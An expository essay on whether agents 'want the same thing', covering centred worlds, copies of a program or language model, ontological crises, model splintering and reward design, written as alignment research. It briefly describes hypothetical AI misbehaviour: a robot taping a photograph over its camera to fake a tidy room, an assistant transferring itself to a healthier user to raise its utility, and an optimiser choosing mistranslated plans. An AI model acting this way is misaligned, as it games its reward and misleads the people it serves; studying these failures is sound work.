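Suppose two people are about to dance together, and one wants to lead while the other wants to follow. They have different preferences, but a utility function on possible worlds doesn't show this, because both favour the worlds in which the first leads and the second follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses a similar pair to argue that some wants are not simply wants about the world. If both people want to lead, they want the same thing in one sense, but their wants conflict.

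### Two gods on two mountains

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is. Perhaps they see every part of the world equally well, so they can't tell where they are looking from. A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would learn something, but not which world is actual, because he knew that already.

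Lewis makes the same point about desire. Suppose both gods want their world to be exactly as it is. They want every true proposition to be true and every false one to be false, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them began wanting to be the god with the manna, he would have a new desire but would still want the same world.

Lewis concludes that the objects of belief and desire are properties. Wanting to be healthy is wanting to have the property of being healthy. His account also covers wants about the world at large, because someone who wants a war to end wants to have the property of living in a world where it ends.

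We can say the same thing with centred worlds. A centred world is a triple (w, t, i) of a possible world w, a time t and an individual i who exists in w at t. The philosopher W. V. Quine had earlier considered using centred worlds to describe the desire of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. A world with many similar cats may contain one on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. The cat wants that world centred on the first of these cats and fears it centred on the second, so it doesn't simply want or fear the world itself.

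Lewis thinks decision theory can accommodate this with very little change. He borrows the philosopher John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two such men. One is in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up.

| World | The Stanford man | The Widener man |
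|---|---|---|
| Both go down | gets out | stays lost |
| Both go up | stays lost | gets out |
| Stanford man goes down, Widener man goes up | gets out | gets out |
| Stanford man goes up, Widener man goes down | stays lost | stays lost |

Each row is a world, and each of the eight results belongs to a centred world. Lingens can't assign a single utility to the first row, because he likes it if he is the Stanford man and dislikes it if he is the other. He can assign utilities to the eight results, say 1 for getting out and 0 for staying lost. If he is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has an expected utility of 0.3.

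Choices that extend over time are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that the usual rule for learning from evidence never makes anyone less certain of something they were already certain of, so someone who is certain at 11:30 that it isn't noon yet would have to remain certain of it at noon. Whether a want is satisfied can also depend on the time. Lewis looks forward to being finished with graduate admissions, and next Wednesday evening he will be glad they are over. The world's history contains the same admissions on the same dates whether he considers it now or then. He wants to be at a later point in that history.

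### Can ordinary propositions do the job?

Haecceitists can say that the gods do lack a fact. On their view, there is a second world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and a god who doesn't know who he is doesn't know which of the two worlds is actual. Lewis replies that even if the god knew this and could rule out the second world, he still might not know which of the two mountains in the first world he is on.

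The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks this answer requires something impossible. As Schwarz explains his view, information about who I am is information about where a particular individual is. If I know that this very individual lives on the tallest mountain, I must also know that I live there. The dispute is therefore about whether a god could have complete information about a particular individual without realising that he is that individual.

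Perry keeps ordinary propositions but adds a second component, the state of mind through which someone believes them. He imagines a bear attacking one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking that hiker, but the victim curls up and the other runs for help. On Perry's account, they believe the same proposition through different states, and the victim is in the state he would express by saying "A bear is attacking me." Lewis accepts that this works as well as his own theory but finds it needlessly complicated.

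The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that the self raises any special problem. Someone who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman can search a supermarket for Clark Kent and walk past Superman every time, and this familiar kind of ignorance doesn't involve the self. Cappelen and Dever also argue that people who agree about the facts can act differently because they are able to do different things, which needn't involve any special belief about oneself. If a man's trousers catch fire, he and his friend both want him to drop to the ground and roll, but only he can do it directly.

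Differences in ability can't fully explain why two agents who want the same thing act differently. Suppose two people both want to lead a dance, and a switch within reach of both decides who will. One pushes it left and the other pushes it right, although either could push it in either direction. A sceptic can reply that they want different ordinary propositions to be true, since each wants a different person to lead. This explains why they conflict, but not why "they both want to lead" is also true of them.

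Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, concedes that many standard examples show nothing special about the self. Heimson, a madman, believes that he is David Hume. This is awkward for theories that use possible worlds, because there is no world in which Heimson is Hume. But Heimson's wife may also believe that he is Hume, and her belief raises the same difficulty without being about herself. Ninan still thinks there is a special problem about the self. We expect the content of a belief or desire to explain what people do and to show when they agree, and no single content can do both.

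The hikers, for example, agree about what the bear is doing but act differently. Two hikers in different valleys who each think "A bear is attacking me" will both curl up, but they don't agree about who is in danger, and one may be right while the other is wrong. If Ninan is correct, "wanting the same thing" also stands for two relations. Lewis, Perry and the sceptics disagree about which relation belongs in the content of a want, but they all need a way to describe both.

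### Two copies of one program

Suppose we run two copies of one program in a shared environment. The program's goal is to increase "the resources that I control", and there are 10 units of resources. Let r₁(w) and r₂(w) be the amounts that copy 1 and copy 2 control in world w. The goal in the source code is then

U(w, i) = rᵢ(w),

where i is whichever agent is running the code. This formula is the same in both copies, but it doesn't assign a number to a world until we say who i is. If i is copy 1, it gives r₁, and if i is copy 2, it gives r₂.

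| World | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share equally | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Copy 1 takes most | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Copy 2 takes most | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Copy 1 grabs and spoils some | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Copy 1 prefers the last world to an equal share, and copy 2 prefers the equal share. As long as nothing is spoiled, r₂ = 10 − r₁, so any gain for one copy is a loss for the other. Their preferences over these divisions are therefore opposed, even though their programs match character for character.

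If the program's goal is r₁ + r₂ instead, the copies agree about every pair of worlds. They are indifferent between the first three and like the fourth least. The value no longer depends on which copy i is, so the source code alone determines a utility function on worlds. In general, a utility function on centred worlds gives two agents the same preferences between worlds if it ranks those worlds the same way whichever of the two we put at the centre, even if the utilities themselves differ.

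This agreement may not hold if a third copy is added. If the code refers to "the resources that copies 1 and 2 control", the third copy will work for the other two and place no value on what it controls. If the code instead refers to "the resources that copies of me control", the total includes the third copy's share, but someone then has to decide whether a copy with one altered line still counts as a copy.

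### Three tests

We could say that two agents want the same thing if they have the same utility function on worlds, apart from differences of scale. We could instead require the same function on centred worlds. Or we could ask whether they agree about what to do in each epistemic state, meaning everything an agent has observed and believes at a given moment. The last test doesn't mention worlds, so it might help when the agents have different ontologies. The tests give different answers in the following cases, where Mira is a person with an AI assistant.

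| Agents and goals | Same on worlds? | Same on centred worlds? | Same judgement in each epistemic state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, "resources that I control" | No | Yes | Not once they know which copy they are |
| Two copies, r₁ + r₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two reward learners, each wanting its own reward | No | Yes | Not once they know which learner they are |
| Mira wants to be healthy, and her assistant wants Mira to be healthy | Yes | No | Only while Mira knows who she is |

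In the test of judgements, you judge the other agent's situation by your own values. Suppose we ask what an AI that wants only paperclips should do, given everything it has observed and believes. You will probably say that it should stop making them. If you instead imagined having its whole mind, including its goal, you would say that it should make paperclips, and by that method any two agents would agree.

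By this test, the two copies disagree. Copy 1 thinks copy 2 should hand over its units, and copy 2 thinks it should keep them. But suppose the copies have exactly the same information, and neither knows which one it is. If the program is deterministic, they will make the same choice. If both grab, they spoil four units and end up with 3 each. If both share, they get 5 each. Each copy cares only about its own resources, but both judge that sharing is right in that situation. Once each is told which copy it is, they disagree. Their goals stayed the same and only their information changed, so the test seems to measure something other than what they want.

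The test that uses centred worlds has a different weakness. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. We can define a function that gives the number of paperclips if the first AI is at the centre and the number of staples if the second is. Each AI maximises this function from its own position, so by this test they want the same thing. We could define such a function for any two agents, just as we could find a utility function for any record of choices.

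To avoid this, we could ban functions that mention particular individuals. "The resources that I control" would pass, because it applies one description to everyone, but so would "paperclips if my serial number is odd, and staples if it is even". We would still have to decide which features of an agent are allowed to affect what it wants, which is the same sort of decision as choosing which features of a world count as part of an outcome.

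Suppose two robots run the same reward-learning program, and each is rewarded for tidying its own room. If each ends up wanting a high reading on its own reward signal, they want different things, like the two copies, because the signals are physically distinct. When only one charged battery is left, each will want it for itself. If they have instead learned to want tidy rooms anywhere, they can agree to give the battery to whichever robot can tidy more with it. Both kinds of robot would earn the same reward in training as long as each can affect only its own room.

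### A person and her assistant

Wanting to be healthy is one of Lewis's examples of a want about oneself. Mira's utility function on centred worlds gives the health of whoever is at the centre, while her assistant's gives Mira's health, whoever is at the centre. The two functions agree when Mira is at the centre, so she and her assistant rank worlds in the same way, which is presumably what she wants from it. If the assistant had the same function as Mira on centred worlds, it would try to keep itself in good condition and would care about her only as far as that helped.

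Even so, Mira and her assistant can disagree. Suppose she wakes up in hospital without her memory. She knows that Mira is in bed 1 and another patient is in bed 2, and she is 70% confident that she is the one in bed 2. She can choose which bed gets the only dose of medicine. She chooses bed 2, because she wants to be healthy herself. Her assistant would choose bed 1, even if it shared her doubts about who was choosing. Their agreement about worlds leads to the same choices only as long as she knows which person she is.

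The goal of a program with many users is more likely to refer to "the person I assist" than to Mira by name. Two copies that serve different people can then conflict over a single doctor's appointment, like the copies that wanted resources. An assistant with this goal can also raise its utility without improving anyone's health. If Mira's health is 4 on some scale and Tom's is 9, the assistant can raise its utility from 4 to 9 by having itself transferred to Tom. The transfer would not raise its utility if its goal referred to Mira in particular.

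Lewis's account of beliefs about other people relies on descriptions of this kind. To believe something about Mira is, roughly, to believe it about the person to whom you have a certain relation, such as having seen or worked for her. Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, argues that this account fails when extended to wishes. Suppose the assistant wishes that Mira had always been so healthy that she never needed its help. The wish makes sense, but if "Mira" means "the person I assist", the assistant is wishing for a world in which it has never assisted the person it assists, and there is no such world.

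Ninan proposes marking more than one individual. In a multi-centred world, one marked individual represents the agent, and others represent people the agent is acquainted with. We stipulate whom each one represents, whatever their relation to the agent in that world. The assistant's wish is then satisfied in worlds where the individual marked for Mira is healthy and has never met the individual marked for the assistant.

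### The same pattern at a later time

Copies can also exist at different times. Oesterheld (2018) encounters this problem in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* while trying to define the preferences of any physical object. His model is a kind of cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule. The model contains only patterns of cells, none of which is labelled as an agent, and Oesterheld asks how plausible it is that a given pattern has a given utility function u.

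He treats u as a hypothesis about why the pattern is there, as if someone who wanted to maximise u had chosen it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(u | pattern at step i) = P(pattern at step i | u) · P(u) / P(pattern at step i).

Each utility function u assigns a value to an entire history of the automaton. A utility function scores well if it is plausible to begin with, for example because it is simple, and if choosing this pattern would be a good way to maximise it.

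The formula includes the time step i for a reason. Suppose exactly the same pattern occupies the same cells at step 100 and again at step 900. If we looked only at the pattern, we would have to assign the same utility functions to both. The earlier pattern then couldn't have a preference about its own happiness without having the same preference about the happiness of the later one. Once we include the time, the first can care about what happens to it around step 100 and the second about what happens to it around step 900. (A pattern's definition already includes its cells, so duplicates in different places don't cause this problem.)

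Oesterheld considers another solution, in which both patterns have the same utility function but it applies only to history from the moment each pattern begins to exist. He objects that this ignores ways in which the past may depend on what an agent does now. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, depends on such a link. Suppose a very reliable predictor donated €1 million to a hospital yesterday if it expected you to turn down €1,000 today, and donated nothing otherwise. A utility function that covers only today onwards can't assign any value to yesterday's donation for its own sake, even if you think your choice today makes a difference to it.

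This is a good reason not to discard the past, but it doesn't count against centred worlds, because a centred world contains the whole history and marks one point in it. An agent can therefore care about both what is happening to it now and what happened yesterday. The two patterns could then have the same utility function on centred worlds but different utility functions on histories, like the two copies of the program.

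### Would a language model side with its copies?

Companies often run many instances of the same language model at once, so it matters in practice whether an instance favours itself, its copies or a common result. No experiment seems to have settled this yet. A cleaner test than most would let an instance choose between getting 6 units of something it values while another system gets 1, or each getting 5. The other system would be a copy of the model in some trials and an unrelated model in others.

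| What the choosing instance cares about | Choice when the other is a copy | Choice when the other is a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own units | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Units that go to itself and its copies | 5 and 5 | 6 and 1 |
| The total | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Only one instance should choose. If both chose at the same time, a selfish instance might cooperate because, like the unlabelled copies that shared, it expected its copy to do whatever it did. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model values the units and isn't just repeating what people usually say about fairness.

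Even a clear result in the second row would have two interpretations. If "I" refers to the instance having this conversation, the model cares about its copies as well as itself. But if "I" refers to the trained network that all the instances share, the units that go to a copy are its own, and it is being selfish.

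## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

An agent that learns may come to describe the world in new terms, and its goal may then refer to things that no longer appear in the description. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to describe the world. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it no longer has the inputs for that calculation.

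Let O₀ be the set of states in the old ontology, O₁ the set in the new one, and U a utility function that gives a number to each state in O₀. The states in O₁ aren't inputs to U, so U gives them no value, not even zero. Until someone extends U, the agent neither ranks one new state above another nor is indifferent between them.

A designer could avoid the problem by making the goal about sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about the agent's effects on its surroundings, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that stands for them. For example, a robot that wanted its camera to show a tidy room could tape a photograph of one over the lens.

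### Diamonds made of atoms

A thought experiment in AI safety shows that even a precise goal can fail. Suppose we want a machine with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so we don't have to define anything as difficult as happiness. But the machine's programmers know only atomic physics. Every hypothesis the machine can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms bonded to four others.

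The machine then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. We would like it to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, but it can't consider that hypothesis. The simplest hypothesis it can consider may be that the universe is made of indivisible atoms and contains a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and it is hard to say what that would lead it to do in our world.

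Even with the right hypotheses, a machine can choose the wrong plan if its utility function relies on its old picture of the world. Suppose it gives nuclear universes a probability of 99.9% and the simulation 0.1%, but its utility function still counts only grams of diamond made of indivisible atoms. One plan would make a million tonnes of diamond if the universe is nuclear, and another would make one gram if the machine is inside the simulation. The first plan is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.001 · 1 = 0.001, so the machine chooses the second. An agent that gave nuclear universes a probability of zero would make the same choice, since only the product of probability and utility matters.

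To fix this, we need a rule that leads the machine to count nuclei with six protons. The old atomic definition also doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Similarly, our ordinary idea of a person doesn't tell us how much to care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all of our mental abilities. The machine could ask its programmers, but it won't be able to identify them if its definition of "programmer" also refers to indivisible atoms.

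A real system would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because its ontology can also change when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function over from an old model of the world to a new one when both have a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation but never sees the state itself. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two models can have different states, but their actions and observations are the same.

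The translation uses a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of a state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where t runs over the old states.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should pair up the corresponding states, and if they are almost identical, it should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a second map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, to predict the effect of an action in the new model, we can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction.

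The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far an approximate distribution Q is from a distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₛ P(s) · log[P(s) / Q(s)].

It is zero when they are the same. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms test the old model as a substitute for the new one, and the other two do the reverse. (The terms for observations follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula can't be multiplied together.)

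De Blanc's test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the translation below, with cells numbered from the left. The last column shows what the same map would do for an agent that wanted to be in old cell 3 instead.

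| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

One step shows what the method minimises. An agent in new cell 3 that moves right ends up in new cell 4. In the old model, the same agent starts in cell 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each, and moves to cell 3 or 4. Translating this back with φ⁻¹ gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, so the divergence for this step is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. The divergence would be infinite if the translation gave the true result a probability of zero. If each of the four old cells stood for exactly one new cell, at least one of the five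 new cells would be left out, so φ⁻¹ has to divide its probabilities.

The method gives a less obvious answer when the goal is old cell 3. In the shorter corridor, this cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions apply to different cells, and the translation gives more weight to the one next to the right end. An agent that wanted to be in old cell 3 because of a lamp two steps from the left end would go to the wrong place.

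De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the round trip returns an agent in the new middle cell to that cell with a probability of only 0.276. It is more likely to put the agent in the cell to the left or right.

Hidden differences can make the answer arbitrary. Suppose a sealed cupboard contains a vase that is either whole or broken, and nothing the robot can do or observe depends on which. Both its old and new models have these two states. De Blanc's criterion gives a perfect score to a translation that matches whole with whole and broken with broken, but also to one that swaps them. After the swap, a robot that wanted the vase whole would now want it broken. We could tell from the states' names which translation is right, but the method is designed not to use them.

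De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. His program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, though a better map may exist.

### Finding the diamonds in a model

Researchers use the term ontology identification for the general task of finding which features of an AI's learned model correspond to a goal stated in familiar terms. If the old goal is a utility function U on histories, the difficulty is in finding a map f from the new model's histories to old ones. Once we have f, the new utility of a history h is U(f(h)), or the probability-weighted average of U if f gives several old histories with probabilities.

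The theoretical agent AIXI shows how difficult this can be. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. We know what each program's output means because it predicts what the agent's camera will show. But one successful program might simulate atoms, while another might calculate the pictures in a completely different way, and we have no general rule for finding the part of either program that represents diamonds.

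We could allow only models with objects and causes, then search them for things bonded to four similar things in the right arrangement. We could also search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but a jeweller's advertisement would fit that description too.

Whichever method we choose has to be extremely reliable, because the AI will search for plans that score well. Suppose the map mistranslates one plan in a million, and each of those plans scores 100, while no correctly translated plan scores above 90. An AI that compares a billion plans will then find about a thousand mistranslated plans and choose one of them.

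*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists ontological crises among the open problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment. The problem also arises when an agent builds a more intelligent successor. The successor has to respect its builder's goals, even though the builder is easy to manipulate and "not even using the right ontology". Humans who build a very capable AI may be in the builder's position.

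### Wanting what we can't observe

People care about hidden things too. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth describes human values as a function of latent variables, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. We see light and infer trees, cars and other people's feelings. Most of us want strangers, even ones we will never hear of, to be happy and not just look happy.

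Values are hard to learn from people's judgements when they concern things people can't see. Suppose an AI shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a remote place, but the pictures don't show it, so you rank that world highly. When the pictures do show mass graves, you rank the world low. The AI may conclude that you want genocides to stay hidden. Observing your choices doesn't solve this, because they depend on your estimates of what you can't see, and they reveal little about how much you care about people whose lives you can't affect.

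Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. For example, the owner of the vase might leave a lamp on at night so that her grandmother's ghost won't be lonely. Her robot wants to help her, but its model contains no ghosts. If it uses her model, its predictions may be wrong or may leave out the effects of a technology she has never heard of. If it uses its own model, her goal isn't defined. Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model.

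Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the problem's name, replied that no general rule should settle this, because the right answer depends on the person's preferences. After learning that there are no ghosts, the owner might turn the lamp off, leave it on because it reminds her of her grandmother, or decide that what matters is visiting her living relatives. A map that finds the closest match to "ghost" can't determine which of these she would want.

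Demski also argues that the robot should use the owner's beliefs as well as her values. If she trusts the robot's model, her own way of judging evidence will lead her to accept its predictions, so the robot loses nothing by using her beliefs. If she doesn't trust it, she has reason to object to plans that depend on it. He wants the robot to learn which ways of forming and revising beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not to copy her mistakes. This seems a better answer for the ghost than a structural map, though the robot would have to learn something even harder to observe than her present preferences.

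### One feature becomes two

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studies the change from one model of the world to another. He describes a model as a set of features, the situations it covers, and a probability distribution that connects the features. When an agent moves to a finer model, its goal may have several equally reasonable translations, a problem Armstrong calls model splintering.

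Suppose an AI learns to count red objects, and every red object in its training is a cube while every blue one is an egg. Its original model records only colour, and a finer model also records shape. A translated reward R* has to agree with the old reward R in all the old situations, so R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every old situation e as described in the finer model, where q is the map that ignores shape. Several rewards meet this condition, including one based on the number of red objects and one based on the number of cubes.

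| Scene | Count red objects | Count cubes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 red cubes and 5 blue eggs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 red eggs | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 blue cubes | 0 | 6 | 3 |

All three rewards agree on the first scene, which is like those in training. In the other two scenes, the first and third rewards favour the red eggs, while the second favours the blue cubes.

Other rewards fit the training scenes too, such as "count every red object except the one on the left-hand shelf". Armstrong excludes them by comparing only the simpler translations, so the result depends on the language we use to measure simplicity. It can also depend on the order in which the AI learns. If the AI encounters red eggs while it still records only colour, its reward becomes "count red objects", which has only one natural translation when the AI begins to record shape. If it goes directly from the training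 model to one with both features, it has to choose between colour and shape. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one from training, so that the intermediate steps don't hide the ambiguity.

A splintered goal is a good reason for an AI to act cautiously or ask its owner what she meant. She can probably say whether she wanted red things or cubes. But an older word like "honour" may have split into several ideas that she ranks differently on different days, and then she may have no answer. The AI can also fail without any change in its model. A program that learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs will misclassify a white cat, even though it describes pictures the same way as before.

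### One ontology for every agent

We could state a goal in terms that every physical theory shares, so that it doesn't need translating each time the agent's theory of physics changes. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, does this by describing the world in terms of the computations that take place in it. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, explains the "infra-Bayesian" part. Ordinary Bayesian analysis assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and Kosoy wanted a theory that works without this assumption. The diamond maximiser failed partly because the assumption was false. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the act whose worst-case expected loss is smallest.

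The theory also has to define when the universe runs a program. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 have four possible combinations of results: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a complete physical history is compatible with only 00 and 01, the history determines that the first program outputs 0 but leaves the second program's output open. The first program is therefore running somewhere in that history, and the second isn't. The agent's losses depend on these sets of compatible combinations and on the programs' true results. A mathematical rule called the bridge transform converts beliefs about physics and computation into beliefs about which programs are running, so theories with completely different physical states can use the same loss function.

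The theory originally had a serious restriction called monotonicity, which meant that running more programs could never make things worse. The destruction of the universe was therefore always the worst possible outcome, and creating another, separate universe could never be bad overall. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room. It can prefer either room to the other, but it has to consider having both experiences at least as good as having one, and having one at least as good as having none. The theory therefore could not describe anyone who would prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know" when a reader asked how the theory could then model humans.

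The restriction comes from the bridge transform. Whenever it allows a set of programs to be running, it also allows every other program to be running. An agent that disliked some programs and planned for the worst case would have to plan for a universe that runs them all, whatever it did.

A later proposal, *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, starts instead from the possibilities in which the fewest programs are running, which removes the restriction. But under this rule, an agent that knows nothing about how physics and computation are related is confident that they are unconnected. Learning more can then add possibilities that the rule had excluded, though we would expect it only to remove some. The proposal also lacks a theory of how such agents would learn.

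In this framework, all agents' reward functions have the same inputs, so it is easy to define when two agents have the same reward function. But someone who wants diamonds, or wants her grandmother's vase to stay intact, still has to translate that goal into facts about computations, though only once if she succeeds. The framework helps more with goals about minds, at least if having an experience is a matter of running the right program.

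### When one agent's concepts are a function of another's

Two people can usually talk about trees or the temperature without agreeing on fundamental physics. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which such concepts are guaranteed to translate from one agent's model to another's. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same probabilistic predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

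Both agents' variables must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent variable. The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λ also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close to being one. We can measure it in any fairly large portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion are almost independent of those of another some distance away.

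Redundancy means that we can calculate Λ from X₁ or from X₂ and always get the same answer. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are the two calculations. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Λ must have a single value for each value of Bob's variable. To prove the converse, note that Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's even in this case, X₁ must determine it. By the same reasoning, X₂ must too.

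The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose unknown bias is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority in one batch almost determines the majority in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. So anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

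Many situations have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain half the time, and their reports agree 90% of the time. Because the reports sometimes disagree, a variable that we could calculate with certainty from either one would have to be constant, so it couldn't explain why they usually agree. Alice might explain the agreement by a hidden storm system, while Bob uses the first station's report to predict the second's. Their predictions can match even though Bob's model contains nothing that corresponds to Alice's storm.

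A small error in bits can also matter a great deal. A fact with a one-in-a-million chance of being true carries only about 0.00002 bits of information, so a translation with an error of 0.001 bits could lose it completely, even if it is the one thing a person cares about. The measure weights errors by how likely they are, not by how bad they are. An AI that searches for unusual plans may also make an unlikely fact much more likely.

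Wentworth and Lorell's paper is purely theoretical, but they cite evidence that trained neural networks share concepts with us and with each other. Researchers have found many features in networks that people can interpret, and they have successfully merged parts of different networks. An older experiment, reported in *Asking without Telling* (2020), tested the idea more directly, although it didn't test the conditions in the theorem. Researchers looked for categories in ELMo and BERT, two early language models, and compared them with categories that people had labelled. ELMo had a recognisable category for people and BERT had one for dates, and both distinguished small numbers from large ones. The method could miss structure that was present, so failing to find a match is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. A match also doesn't show that the network would apply the category as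 we do in a situation unlike any in its training.

### The owner's room and the robot's

The owner and the robot live in the same room and may agree about everything its camera will show, but their descriptions can still divide the possible worlds differently. Her goal translates exactly into the robot's description if she assigns the same utility to any two worlds that the description treats as one state.

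Suppose a world with her grandmother's vase is worth 10 to her, a world with the replica a burglar left in its place is worth 2, and the robot's model puts both in the state "blue vase by the window". Any value we give that state will be wrong by at least 4 for one of the two worlds, and 6 is the value that keeps the larger error down to 4. Better reasoning about her values won't help the robot, because its model doesn't distinguish the two worlds.

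If the robot's model is finer than hers, we can translate her utility function exactly by giving every new state the value of the old class that contains it. But this assumes she doesn't care about any of the new differences. Suppose the robot can distinguish clay that will last for centuries from clay that will crumble within a year. She treated both as "vase whole" because she didn't know there was a difference. An exact translation makes the robot indifferent to a difference she would care about as soon as she heard of it.

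Natural latents give her a way to get some distinctions into the robot's model. If the original has a maker's mark and is heavier than the replica, either the mark or the weight is enough to tell which vase is on the floor. Suppose also that the mark and the weight are related only through which vase it is. Then any model that predicts both correctly and fully explains the connection between them must contain the difference between the vases. To make the robot value the original, she would still have to identify which variable in its model records that difference.

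## How can an AI's objective say which differences matter?

Once the owner has found the variable in the robot's model that separates the original vase from the replica, she still has to make the robot's objective depend on it, and do the same for everything else in the house she would be sorry to lose. A designer can choose what the reward depends on, penalise change in general, stop the AI from comparing certain outcomes, or have it learn from people which differences they care about.

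### What the reward depends on

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. A household robot's reward could depend on what its camera shows, on the state of the room, or on everything that has happened since it started work.

| What the robot does | Camera picture at six | Toys and vase at six | History |
|---|---|---|---|
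| Tidies up and goes round the vase | Tidy room, blue vase | Tidy, blue vase | Nothing broken |
| Tapes a photograph of a tidy room over the lens | Tidy room, blue vase | Untidy, blue vase | Lens covered |
| Tidies up, breaks the vase and puts a perfect copy in its place | Tidy room, blue vase | Tidy, blue vase | Vase broken |

A reward that depends only on the camera picture has to be the same in all three cases. A reward that depends only on the toys and the vase can penalise the taped lens but not the copy, while a reward that depends on the whole history can penalise both. But the designer has far more to specify when rewarding histories, and as Shah's construction showed, any behaviour maximises some reward on histories. A common compromise is to add a few facts about the past to the state, such as whether the robot has broken anything since noon.

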